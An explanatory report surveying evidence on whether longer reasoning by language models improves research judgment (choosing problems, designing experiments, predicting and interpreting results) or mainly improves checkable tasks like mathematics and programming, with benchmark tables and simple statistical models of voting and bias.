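# Whether longer reasoning improves research judgment or only checkable problem solving

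## What are longer reasoning and research judgment?

Longer reasoning means that a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes out more of its working before it gives an answer. Research judgment is the ability to choose a problem, design an experiment, predict the outcome and interpret the result. Longer reasoning tends to bring large gains on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. It also improves experiment design, though those gains are less certain. Researchers have run too few tests on the choice of problems to say confidently whether longer reasoning helps with it.

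The question matters in practice because AI companies are handing parts of AI research to AI systems. Leading companies report that agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) write much of their code and support a growing number of experiments. But Kanke (2026) notes in *rTaste* that when the evaluation organisation METR assessed the risks of agents inside four such companies, it found no sign that any company was letting agents decide its research priorities or budget. If longer reasoning improved judgment, a company could use computing power it already owns to get better research decisions. Otherwise, better decisions would have to come from new models, new training methods or people.

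### Reasoning tokens and reasoning effort

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reasoning tokens are the text a model generates to work through a problem before its final answer, and their number measures how long it reasons. OpenAI's developer documentation gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the complexity of the problem. The company hides the reasoning text from developers but charges for it as output. Recent models can also reason, call a tool such as a web search, and then reason again about the results.

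Users usually control how much a model reasons through a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's scale runs from none through low, medium and high to max, though not every model offers every level. The setting influences the amount of reasoning but doesn't fix it. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Anthropic's Claude models determine for each request whether to reason at all, and no level guarantees reasoning on every request, according to *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. It is therefore better for experimenters to count the tokens than to report only "low" and "max", since those labels don't show how much more the model reasoned at max.

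Agents add a further complication, because raising their effort setting increases both how much they reason and how much they act. Anthropic applies its effort setting to every token a model produces, including the text of the answer and the calls to tools. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a model at higher effort reads more files, runs more tests and double-checks more before it returns to the user.

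### Three ways to spend more computation

Longer reasoning is one form of inference-time scaling, which means using more computation when running a model rather than when training it. The other forms are making more attempts and taking more actions. All three make the model more expensive to use, but they work differently.

A model that reasons for longer extends a single chain of thought. Each new token can draw on everything before it, so the model can break a problem into parts, try a second approach or recheck a step that looks wrong. It receives no new outside information while it reasons, so any improvement has to come from what it learned in training and the question it was given.

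With more attempts, the model answers the same question many times and something then selects among the answers. Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

so a model that solves a problem only 5% of the time will produce at least one correct solution in 50 attempts about 92% of the time. The catch is the selection. If the answers are computer programs, a set of tests can pick out one that works. If they are 50 proposals for a research project, picking the best one already takes research judgment, and a selector that picks at random is back at 5%.

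A team of agents is a more elaborate version of the same idea. Kanke gave six models recent papers on language processing and had each model propose experiments, once as a single researcher and once as a team. In the team, two copies of the model drafted experiments independently, another criticised the drafts, and a lead revised or merged them into five final proposals. The average cost per set of proposals rose from about $15 to about $24, but their quality did not clearly improve overall.

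An agent can also take more steps. A scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, lets the model read more papers, write more code or run more experiments. Unlike the other two methods, this one brings in new information, which makes it powerful but also makes the results hard to interpret. An agent that runs ten experiments may reach a better conclusion than one that runs five because it has seen more data, even if it is no better at judging which experiments to run.

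### From checkable to hard-to-verify tasks

A task is checkable, or verifiable, when someone can score the result quickly and reliably. When a task is hard to verify, people have to judge success by expert opinion or by outcomes that may be years away. Checkability is separate from difficulty. A proof that takes mathematicians decades to find may take a computer only minutes to check. A researcher can choose between two project proposals in half an hour and never learn whether the choice was right.

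Formal proof is highly checkable. When a mathematician or a model writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the software checks every step and gives the same verdict each time. A little judgment is still needed. Miranda (2026) argues in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* that somebody has to decide whether the theorem in the file is the theorem they meant.

Other research decisions are much harder to check, such as which AI safety project a team should work on for the next six months. Safety work often involves forecasting how future AI systems will behave, and there is no ground truth yet for scoring those forecasts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of this kind of judgment, therefore scored models by their agreement with experienced safety researchers. Qualities such as novelty and interestingness also lack a ground truth. According to *Autonomous Research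 Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, benchmarks for these qualities rely instead on other models as judges, human ratings, or substitutes such as overlap with the existing literature.

Expert opinion is an unreliable standard because experts disagree. The natural comparison for a model scored against expert labels is the human agreement rate, which is how often other experts agree with those labels. If other experts agree with 75% of the labels, a model that matches 75% is doing about as well as an expert would, and we shouldn't expect it to score 100%.

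Experiment design is only partly checkable. For example, a researcher might have to select training text for a small language model from a large pool of raw web pages. The researcher can check the final result by training the model and measuring its loss (how badly it predicts text it has not seen). But there is no quick test of whether the fourth experiment was a good use of computing time, or whether a different one would have been more informative. The final loss reflects all of these decisions together. A selection method that works best on a small model might also fail on a large one, and the researcher can't tell that from the small model's loss.

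Most existing tests of AI systems use tasks that are fairly easy to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for tracking how much of AI research has been automated, found that current evaluations of research ability mostly cover software engineering, with less on generating and selecting ideas. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says that tests made of text-only, easily graded questions that human experts can answer in a few hours are obsolete, because models now score near the top on them.

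### The four parts of research judgment

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark of experiment design, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) describe it as deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from the results. They credit this description to Yilin Huang's 2026 position paper *Why AI R&D Benchmarks Need to Measure Research Judgment Separately*, and they contrast research judgment with implementation, which means writing code, fixing it and running the experiments.

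A poor final score can result from a bad idea or from a good idea and a bug in the code, and the score is the same in both cases. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) therefore splits an agent's work into what it chooses to pursue, whether it turns that choice into a valid result, and how it uses the result in its next decision. Weaknesses at different stages need different remedies. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, similarly stresses that confirming a computation is correct requires different observations from confirming that a comparison with earlier literature is useful.

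Huang's three parts are choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Predicting outcomes is a useful fourth. It is arguably more a tool for the other three than a goal of its own, but experimenters can test it separately, and it is easier to score than most judgment because the outcome eventually becomes known.

Mistakes in choosing a research problem do the most harm. Some proposals are far more important or tractable than others, and Baig and colleagues point out that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time and resources. Automation probably makes this worse, because an AI system that writes code quickly and runs many experiments in parallel will pursue an unimportant question just as efficiently as an important one.

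Experiment design matters because AI research uses a lot of computing time, and even a company with very capable AI researchers has a limited number of chips. A compute multiplier expresses skill at experiment design as the experimental computing time a reference expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the researcher being measured needs. If the expert needs 40 hours on a given chip and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. For that piece of work, the model's better design has the same effect as a chip that runs twice as fast.

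A researcher who can predict how a trial will end can skip it and use the time for one whose result is in doubt. Researchers also run small trials to decide whether a larger study is worthwhile. Kanke adds that such a trial is useful only if its outcome is not obvious in advance and the researcher's expectation is accurate enough to act on. By that standard, an agent that is confidently wrong about its own experiments uses its budget poorly even when it runs each one without error.

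How an agent interprets a result determines what it does next. A small improvement in a model's loss may come from the new method, from luck in the random numbers that start the training, or from a fault in the code. If the agent mistakes luck for progress, it builds later experiments on that mistake. A human supervisor might catch the error in a chain of five experiments, but catching it in a chain of five hundred is much harder. The danger is real, since the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) settled on a research direction well before the evidence warranted it.

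### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of reasoning and research judgment tend to run together three claims:

1. Newer models judge research better than older models.
2. Models trained to reason judge research better than models without that training.
3. One and the same model judges research better when it reasons for longer.

Evidence for the claim about newer models is the easiest to collect, since it only takes a test and a list of release dates. Jaffe and Sherburn found a steep rise in skill at experiment design across 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. But a new model differs from its predecessor in size, training data, training methods and often how long it reasons, so release dates don't show which of these differences caused the rise. General progress also doesn't carry over to every kind of judgment. Baig and colleagues tested two models that were at the frontier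 on general tests of agents, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that they picked the researchers' preferred proposals at a rate near chance.

The claim about training concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a technique developers commonly use to teach models to reason. It rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. Comparing an early reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 from 2024, with an ordinary model, such as GPT-4 from 2023, doesn't isolate the effect of this training, because the two differ by more than a year of other improvements. Jaffe and Sherburn also had to give GPT-4 a simpler scaffold because it was a weaker model. A cleaner test would start with two copies of one model, train only one of them to reason, and then give both the same research decisions. Even then, the training might have improved the model's short answers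 too, in which case longer reasoning would explain only part of any improvement.

Only an effort comparison, in which the same model does the same tasks with different amounts of reasoning and everything else is held fixed, tests whether longer reasoning itself helps. Few such experiments exist for research judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested one model on experiment design, and Baig and colleagues tested five on choosing between research proposals. Kanke ran all six models at maximum effort, so that study can rank the models but can't show whether any of them would have done worse with less reasoning. When a model compares two written proposals without tools, a higher effort setting mostly adds reasoning. When a model directs experiments, the experimenter also has to count its actions to avoid crediting reasoning with gains that came from doing more.

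A new model might choose better research problems than its predecessor at every effort setting, yet choose no better at max effort than at low. A company using such a model would waste money by letting it reason for longer, but would improve its research by waiting for the next release.

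## How much does longer reasoning help when answers can be checked?

Models score far higher on many checkable tasks at high reasoning effort than at low. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, nearly tripled its score on a hard programming test. Most of the gain tends to come well before the highest setting, and its size varies greatly with the model and the task. Longer reasoning does little for some questions that have clear answers, such as questions about obscure facts.

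### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download, so outside researchers could read and alter its reasoning.

The improvement in mathematics was large. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a March 2025 Microsoft study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, tested nine models on the 30 problems of that year's AIME, an American school mathematics competition. GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, averaged 7.3%, while the reasoning models R1 and o1 averaged 56.0% and 73.3%.

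These comparisons are between different models, so they can't show how much of the gap came from reasoning length. The token counts suggest that length is a poor predictor of scores across models. R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same problems, but their scores were within three points of each other.

Some early tests also mixed longer reasoning with more attempts. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle tests for AI, tested OpenAI's o3 at two levels of computation, one 172 times the other. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the smaller run used 6 samples and the larger one 1,024. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how long o3 should reason in a single attempt.

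### Effort comparisons in 2026

Comparisons between effort settings give cleaner evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes one on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of difficult programming tasks scored on whether the model's code changes are correct. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the results, reports that Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% at every level, perhaps because most of the tasks were too hard for it.

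Scores on a broader measure also rise with effort. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, a composite score. From low to max effort, output rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, and the score rose from 58 to 66. That averages about 2.3 points for each doubling of tokens. The gain was below that average in the last step, from xhigh to max, which added one point and raised the cost per task by 38%.

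Scores on ARC Prize's puzzles flatten in the same way. In its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, a model has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored over nine points higher on ARC-AGI-2 at medium effort than at low, but less than half a point higher at high effort than at medium. On ARC-AGI-1, max effort cost more than twice as much as high and added half a point. The model's successor still gained a little from max effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at max.

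The table gives the scores at each effort level, with the cost per task in US dollars in brackets where the testers published it.

| Model and test | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, FrontierCode Diamond | 11.5% | – | – | 29.3% | 30.9% |
| Fable 5.1, Intelligence Index | 58 | – | – | 65 (2.72) | 66 (3.76) |
| Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-1 | 88.0% (0.67) | 91.5% (0.91) | 92.0% (1.04) | – | 92.5% (2.33) |
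| Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2 | 62.2% (1.68) | 71.7% (2.39) | 72.1% (2.74) | – | – |
| Opus 5, ARC-AGI-2 | – | – | 88.3% | – | 90.4% |

Some of the flattening near the top occurs because models already solve nearly all of a test's tasks. Opus 5, for example, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort. FrontierCode Diamond is more informative because Fable 5 gained only 1.6 points from the last increase in effort, even though it still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks at max.

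### When effort depends on the scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions. An agent has to explore, discover the goal and rules, and then plan its moves. The score depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, adapted to OpenAI's models, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, with the cost of the whole run:

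| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Cost (US dollars) | Adapted scaffold | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 49,791 | 96.7% | 23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 38,166 | 98.0% | 21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 48,090 | 98.4% | 19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 40,705 | 99.9% | 18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 37,317 | 98.4% | 18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 26,098 | 98.6% | 17,332 |

Raising effort from low to max added 45 points in the standard scaffold but less than one point in the adapted scaffold, which had better memory. Astra scored 98.0% at low effort with the better memory, compared with 62.7% at max effort without it. It mostly needed better memory of its earlier work, but anyone who had tested only the standard scaffold would have concluded that it needed longer reasoning.

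OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations.

Unexpectedly, the run at max effort was the cheapest in both scaffolds, and in the standard scaffold it cost about half as much as the run with no reasoning. This is probably because an agent that works out a game early takes fewer turns, and every turn costs money. Longer reasoning can therefore pay for itself in tasks like these. It is harder to explain why Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as at low effort in the standard scaffold.

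### A three-day run that ended in a proof

These tests only include tasks that somebody already knows how to solve, while research in mathematics also takes on open problems. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used its AI research system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a result in the theory of quantum computing that experts had sought for years. The system used an Anthropic model that isn't publicly available and found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026).

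The theorem implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question by reading exponentially less of the input than an ordinary computer must. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof. Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

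The run shows how far a current system can get in a few days when a machine can check the result. But it is one success at one length, so we can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of extra attempts, the scaffold or the model itself, or estimate how often runs of that length fail. People had also already chosen the problem and stated it precisely, so the run provides little evidence about whether the system could have picked a conjecture worth three days of computing.

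### Harder problems and perfect verifiers

Balachandran and colleagues studied what happens as checkable problems get harder. They used scheduling problems, where a model must find a meeting time that satisfies everyone's constraints, and travelling salesman problems, where it must find the shortest route through a set of points. Both have graded levels of difficulty.

On the scheduling problems, models used more tokens as the constraints tightened and maintained their accuracy fairly well. On the route problems, token use levelled off after about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, while accuracy fell much faster, even for the best models.

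The gains also varied by type of problem. On logic puzzles that involve finding values that satisfy a list of conditions, GPT-4o scored 13.0% and o1 scored 88.9%. On questions about the positions of objects on a map, GPT-4o scored 66.4% and o1 scored 83.8%, a much smaller gap.

To estimate how much room for improvement was left, the researchers gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts at each route problem and used a perfect verifier, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. Accuracy rose from 42% to 95% on an easy set, close to o1's, but barely changed on a hard set.

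A verifier can pick out a good answer among many bad ones, but only if the model produces one. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 256 attempts, that chance is about 92% if the model solves the problem 1% of the time, but only about 2.5% if it solves it 0.01% of the time.

A perfect verifier is also rarely available. The researchers had calculated the shortest routes in advance. Somebody with a new route problem can quickly measure a route's length, but confirming that it is the shortest may be about as hard as finding the shortest route.

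o1 gained more from another arrangement, in which a critic that knew the correct answer commented on each failed attempt without giving the answer away. That resembles a student working with a good tutor, and the feedback brings in information that the model couldn't have produced alone.

All of this concerns models from early 2025, and later models can do much more. In June 2025 the best score in ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* was 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Paying more didn't help much at the time. OpenAI's o3-pro cost about nine times as much per task as o3, both at high effort, and scored lower (4.9% against 6.5%). ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026. Later models can routinely solve puzzles that earlier ones couldn't solve at almost any price, so a score that stays flat as effort increases reflects the model's limits more than the task's difficulty.

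### Questions of fact

Longer reasoning hardly improves answers to factual questions such as a little-known scientist's year of birth, even though those answers are easy to grade. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions. The models had no access to the web or other tools. The researchers varied the effort setting or token budget if a model had one. They kept the other models from ending their reasoning and added the word "Wait", which makes a model continue.

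Longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy for most of the models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but scored almost the same. GPT-5 gained 3–5 points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, a question set that requires combining several facts, but gained nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models improved by over 6 points on another set, SimpleQA, when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because they often couldn't finish reasoning within the smaller budget. Doubling the budget from there added nothing.

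Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. The main cause was that models attempted more questions. Zhao and colleagues had told most of the models to say they didn't know unless they were sure. When gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, reasoned at higher effort, 95% of its new errors on SimpleQA came from questions it had previously declined.

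In one case, the model's reasoning began with a tentative guess that a researcher had received an honour in 2005, then added invented supporting details until the model was fairly sure of a wrong date. Longer reasoning did reduce errors in xAI's Grok-3 mini, but mostly because it declined to answer more questions. On SimpleQA, 93% of the errors it avoided were on questions it declined.

Zhao and colleagues argue that this limit is built in for arbitrary facts, since no amount of reasoning can recover a birthday the model never learned. In mathematics, the solution follows from the problem and general rules, so a model that knows the rules can use them to work toward it. The argument applies only to closed-book questions, because a model that can search the web could use longer reasoning to decide what to look up.

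The finding complicates the simple rule that longer reasoning helps whenever an answer can be checked. Someone with an answer key can quickly check a model's answer about a person's birthday, but the model can't test its guess while it reasons.

### Formal and everyday reasoning

Longer reasoning also helps less with softer skills, even when the test has an answer key. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, found that reasoning models had their largest advantage over general-purpose models on formal problems and made limited progress on the softer skills that real situations tend to require. The comparison is again between different models, so the pattern could reflect what developers trained them on.

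Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, came closer to isolating the effect of the training. They took two identical copies of each small model and trained one on questions and answers, and the other on the same questions with the reasoning written out before the answer. A single large model produced both sets of training text, with its reasoning mode off for the first and on for the second. The experiment did not compare different levels of reasoning effort.

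The copies that learned to reason generally did better, and mathematics gained the most. Among the largest models, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), accuracy changed as follows:

| Kind of task | Trained on answers | Trained on reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | 53.6% | 74.7% | 21.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 76.2% | 90.9% | 14.7 |
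| General, open-ended | 66.1% | 74.2% | 8.1 |
| General, multiple choice | 82.3% | 90.4% | 8.1 |

Part of the difference may come from the higher starting scores on general tasks, which left less room to improve. But when Boizard and colleagues trained the models only on mathematics, the reasoning copies did worse than the plain ones on general open-ended tasks at every size, by 23.6 points for the smallest models and 1.6 for the largest. Plain copies trained on the same problems weren't harmed in this way, so at least in small models, learning to reason about mathematics transferred badly to general tasks.

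The gains also look less impressive after accounting for the extra computation. Reasoning made the training outputs 5 to 20 times longer. For the same computation, a larger model without reasoning usually did as well or better. Reasoning did better only on open-ended tasks, and only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Because the result varied with model size, it may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger.

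### Forcing a model to continue

Extra reasoning can stop helping even in mathematics. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used the "Wait" method on three small models that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, but fell to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell in all three models on all three sets of mathematics problems.

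They suggest that the extra text mainly makes a model's answers more varied. In their simplified picture, answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve, and so does the reward for an answer. Let $d$ be the distance between the model's average answer and the best one, and let $v$ be the variance of the answers plus that of the reward curve. The expected reward is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2v}\right),$$

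which is highest when $v=d^2$. If a model's answers cluster in the wrong place, more variety at first produces some lucky hits. Past that point, it scatters the answers too widely.

Ghosal and colleagues found that the smallest model's answers became more varied as they added "Wait", and concluded that the early gains were an illusion. That seems too strong, because their explanation holds the average answer fixed and so leaves out the possibility that longer reasoning moves a model towards the right answer. Their practical suggestion seems better supported. Splitting a budget of 16,000 tokens among independent attempts and taking the most common answer gave up to 22% higher accuracy than one extended attempt. This method relies on separate attempts often giving the same answer, as they do when answers are numerical.

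In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prompted R1, smaller models derived from it and two other open models to revise their answers to competition problems up to 40 times. The models usually kept their wrong answers and corrected them less than 10% of the time. Two of the models were more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

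Zeng and colleagues also sampled five solutions to each problem and found that the longest were about twice as long as the shortest but no more accurate overall. This is weaker evidence against long reasoning than it appears, since a model may write more because it is stuck.

The "Wait" method differs from how reasoning models learn to work. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the method can make a model switch back and forth between solutions. It also found that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such experiments came from cutting the model off early and then restoring its normal length. Models that learn to reason for longer through reinforcement learning do exceed their earlier peak performance.

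The 2026 results fit this distinction. None of the Claude models in the effort table lost accuracy at a higher setting, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports that performance typically levels off rather than falls with more reasoning time. Some longer tasks are exceptions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 did best at high effort, not max, on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business.

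## Why might longer reasoning help less with judgment?

Longer reasoning will probably help less with research judgment than with mathematics and programming. Developers mostly train models to reason using problems that a computer can check, models often can't recognise a poor research idea, and extra thinking does little to correct errors that a model makes consistently. Research judgment may still improve somewhat, because some habits of careful reasoning should carry over to other tasks and many research decisions depend partly on facts that a model can check.

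### Training on checkable problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model how to use its reasoning tokens by making the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. If rechecking a sum leads to more correct answers, the model learns to recheck sums. Developers can't train a model this way to judge which research project will matter more, because no automatic check can grade the answer. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), mathematics and programming provide clear signals of correctness that are hard to exploit, while good rewards are much harder to design for tasks such as ethical deliberation.

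Aidan McLaughlin made an early version of this argument in *The Problem with Reasoners* (2024), two months after o1's release. McLaughlin claimed that reasoning models "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training" and would therefore disappoint in areas like corporate strategy and philosophy. The essay's evidence was thin and included OpenAI's finding that an early version of o1 did worse than the cheaper GPT-4o at personal writing, and a haiku for which R1's reasoning looked much like an ordinary model's.

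A later experiment suggests that the claim was too strong. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) started with a small model not yet trained to act as an assistant. They trained copies of it on 5,000 prompts each, using the same algorithm and changing only the prompts and the reward. Some copies learned from an automatic check of their answers, while others learned from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

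| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also more than doubled the conversation score, but left it 15 points below what training on conversation achieved. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, didn't close the gap, scoring 65.0% on conversation.

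Some of the improvement in conversation may just come from an untrained model learning to give complete answers. Conversation is also a poor proxy for research judgment, and Yin and colleagues didn't vary the length of reasoning. Still, their results fit a milder version of McLaughlin's argument, that skills learned on checkable problems transfer only partly.

### Recognising a poor idea

Longer reasoning works in mathematics partly because a model can detect when an approach has failed. Suppose a model starts with the hypothesis that $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every whole number $n$. It can try values until it reaches $n=40$, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This disproves the hypothesis, so the model can try something else.

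A model assessing a research proposal rarely has a definite answer to check its judgment against. It can write ten objections and ten replies without establishing whether the project deserves six months of work. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when a model produces varied attempts and has a reliable way to evaluate them. Without reliable evaluation, extra computation may only produce more bad reasoning.

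Models have trouble recognising good answers even in mathematics. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 problems. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. An answer key would have closed the gap, but researchers don't have one for choosing projects.

Asking a model to evaluate its own attempts helps, but it can still choose a wrong answer when another of its attempts is right. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two small models score their own solutions to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems. Even with the researchers' improved scoring method, the solutions the models chose were correct about 14 percentage points less often than a perfect checker's choices would have been.

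A model may also trust its longer reasoning too much. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) took cases where a small model's answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final answer, and showed the model both without saying which was which. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it in 6.7% of cases on a test of academic knowledge and never on a set of narrative puzzles. The research institute Ai2 found that about 38% of the incorrect responses it studied had at first contained the right answer.

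Research ideas are harder to judge than proofs because a flaw does not necessarily make an idea bad. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found that models were better at checking proofs when they reviewed each one several times and rejected it if any review found an error. Taking a majority vote hardly helped, because most reviews missed the error. The strict rule works because a single real error can invalidate a proof. Nearly every research proposal has weaknesses, even the excellent ones, so the same rule would reject almost all of them.

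### Random error and bias

Suppose a researcher asks a model many times how many points a new training method will add to a test score. Random error is the variation among the model's predictions. Bias is the difference between their average and the truth. If the bias is $b$ and individual predictions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent predictions has an expected squared error of

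$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

For example, a method might add 2 points, while the model's predictions of that gain average 5 with a standard deviation of 4. A single prediction would typically be off by 5 points (the square root of 9 + 16), and the average of 16 predictions by about 3.2. Averaging more predictions can't bring the typical error below 3.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to difficult science questions. Random error fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same.

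A model's research judgment could easily have large biases. Published papers report more successes than failures, so a model that learned from them may expect too much of new methods. A model may also lack knowledge that experts gain from experience but rarely write down, such as which kinds of small-scale results tend to disappear in larger models. Longer reasoning can't supply that knowledge, just as it couldn't supply the missing facts in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

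In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether longer reasoning reduces six well-known decision-making biases. The study used 30 management scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't matter. None of the four reasoning models became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. Telling models to restate the numbers before answering slightly reduced one of the biases, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. The reduction appeared in all five scenarios that tested anchoring but fell just short of statistical significance.

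This is direct evidence about judgment, but the test was small and involved little reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens at its highest setting, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any scenario, so the results can't rule out an effect from the much longer reasoning that current models do at max effort.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a bias in how four models evaluated sources, a task close to research. The models responded to whether a source's methods seemed sound but overlooked invalid numbers. The bias was present before they began to reason, and reasoning didn't correct it.

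Buvanesh and colleagues measured random error and bias in models' rankings of their own solutions. As the models used more computation to score solutions, random error generally fell, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that bias would eventually account for 91–99% of the remaining error. The early fall in bias suggests that longer reasoning can reduce some biases, at least on problems with definite answers.

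### Majority voting as a simple model

Majority voting shows how bias can limit the value of extra thinking. Imagine that a model has to pick the better of two research proposals. It makes 25 independent judgments and goes with the majority. If each judgment is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}p^k(1-p)^{25-k}.$$

When $p$ is 0.6, this comes to about 85%. When $p$ is 0.4, it is about 15%, because the model picks the wrong proposal more often than not and voting makes it do so more consistently. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) derived an equivalent formula for questions with two options. It also found that more votes helped GPT-3.5 on easy questions and hurt it on hard ones, so its overall score on a test could rise and then fall as votes were added.

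Now suppose that $p=0.6$ on 60% of questions, so the model leans toward the right answer, and $p=0.4$ on the other 40%, so it leans toward the wrong one.

| Judgments per question | Accuracy where the model leans right | Accuracy where it leans wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 54% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 57% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 59.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

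Spending 25 times as much computation raises accuracy by only five points, and no amount of voting can take it past 60%.

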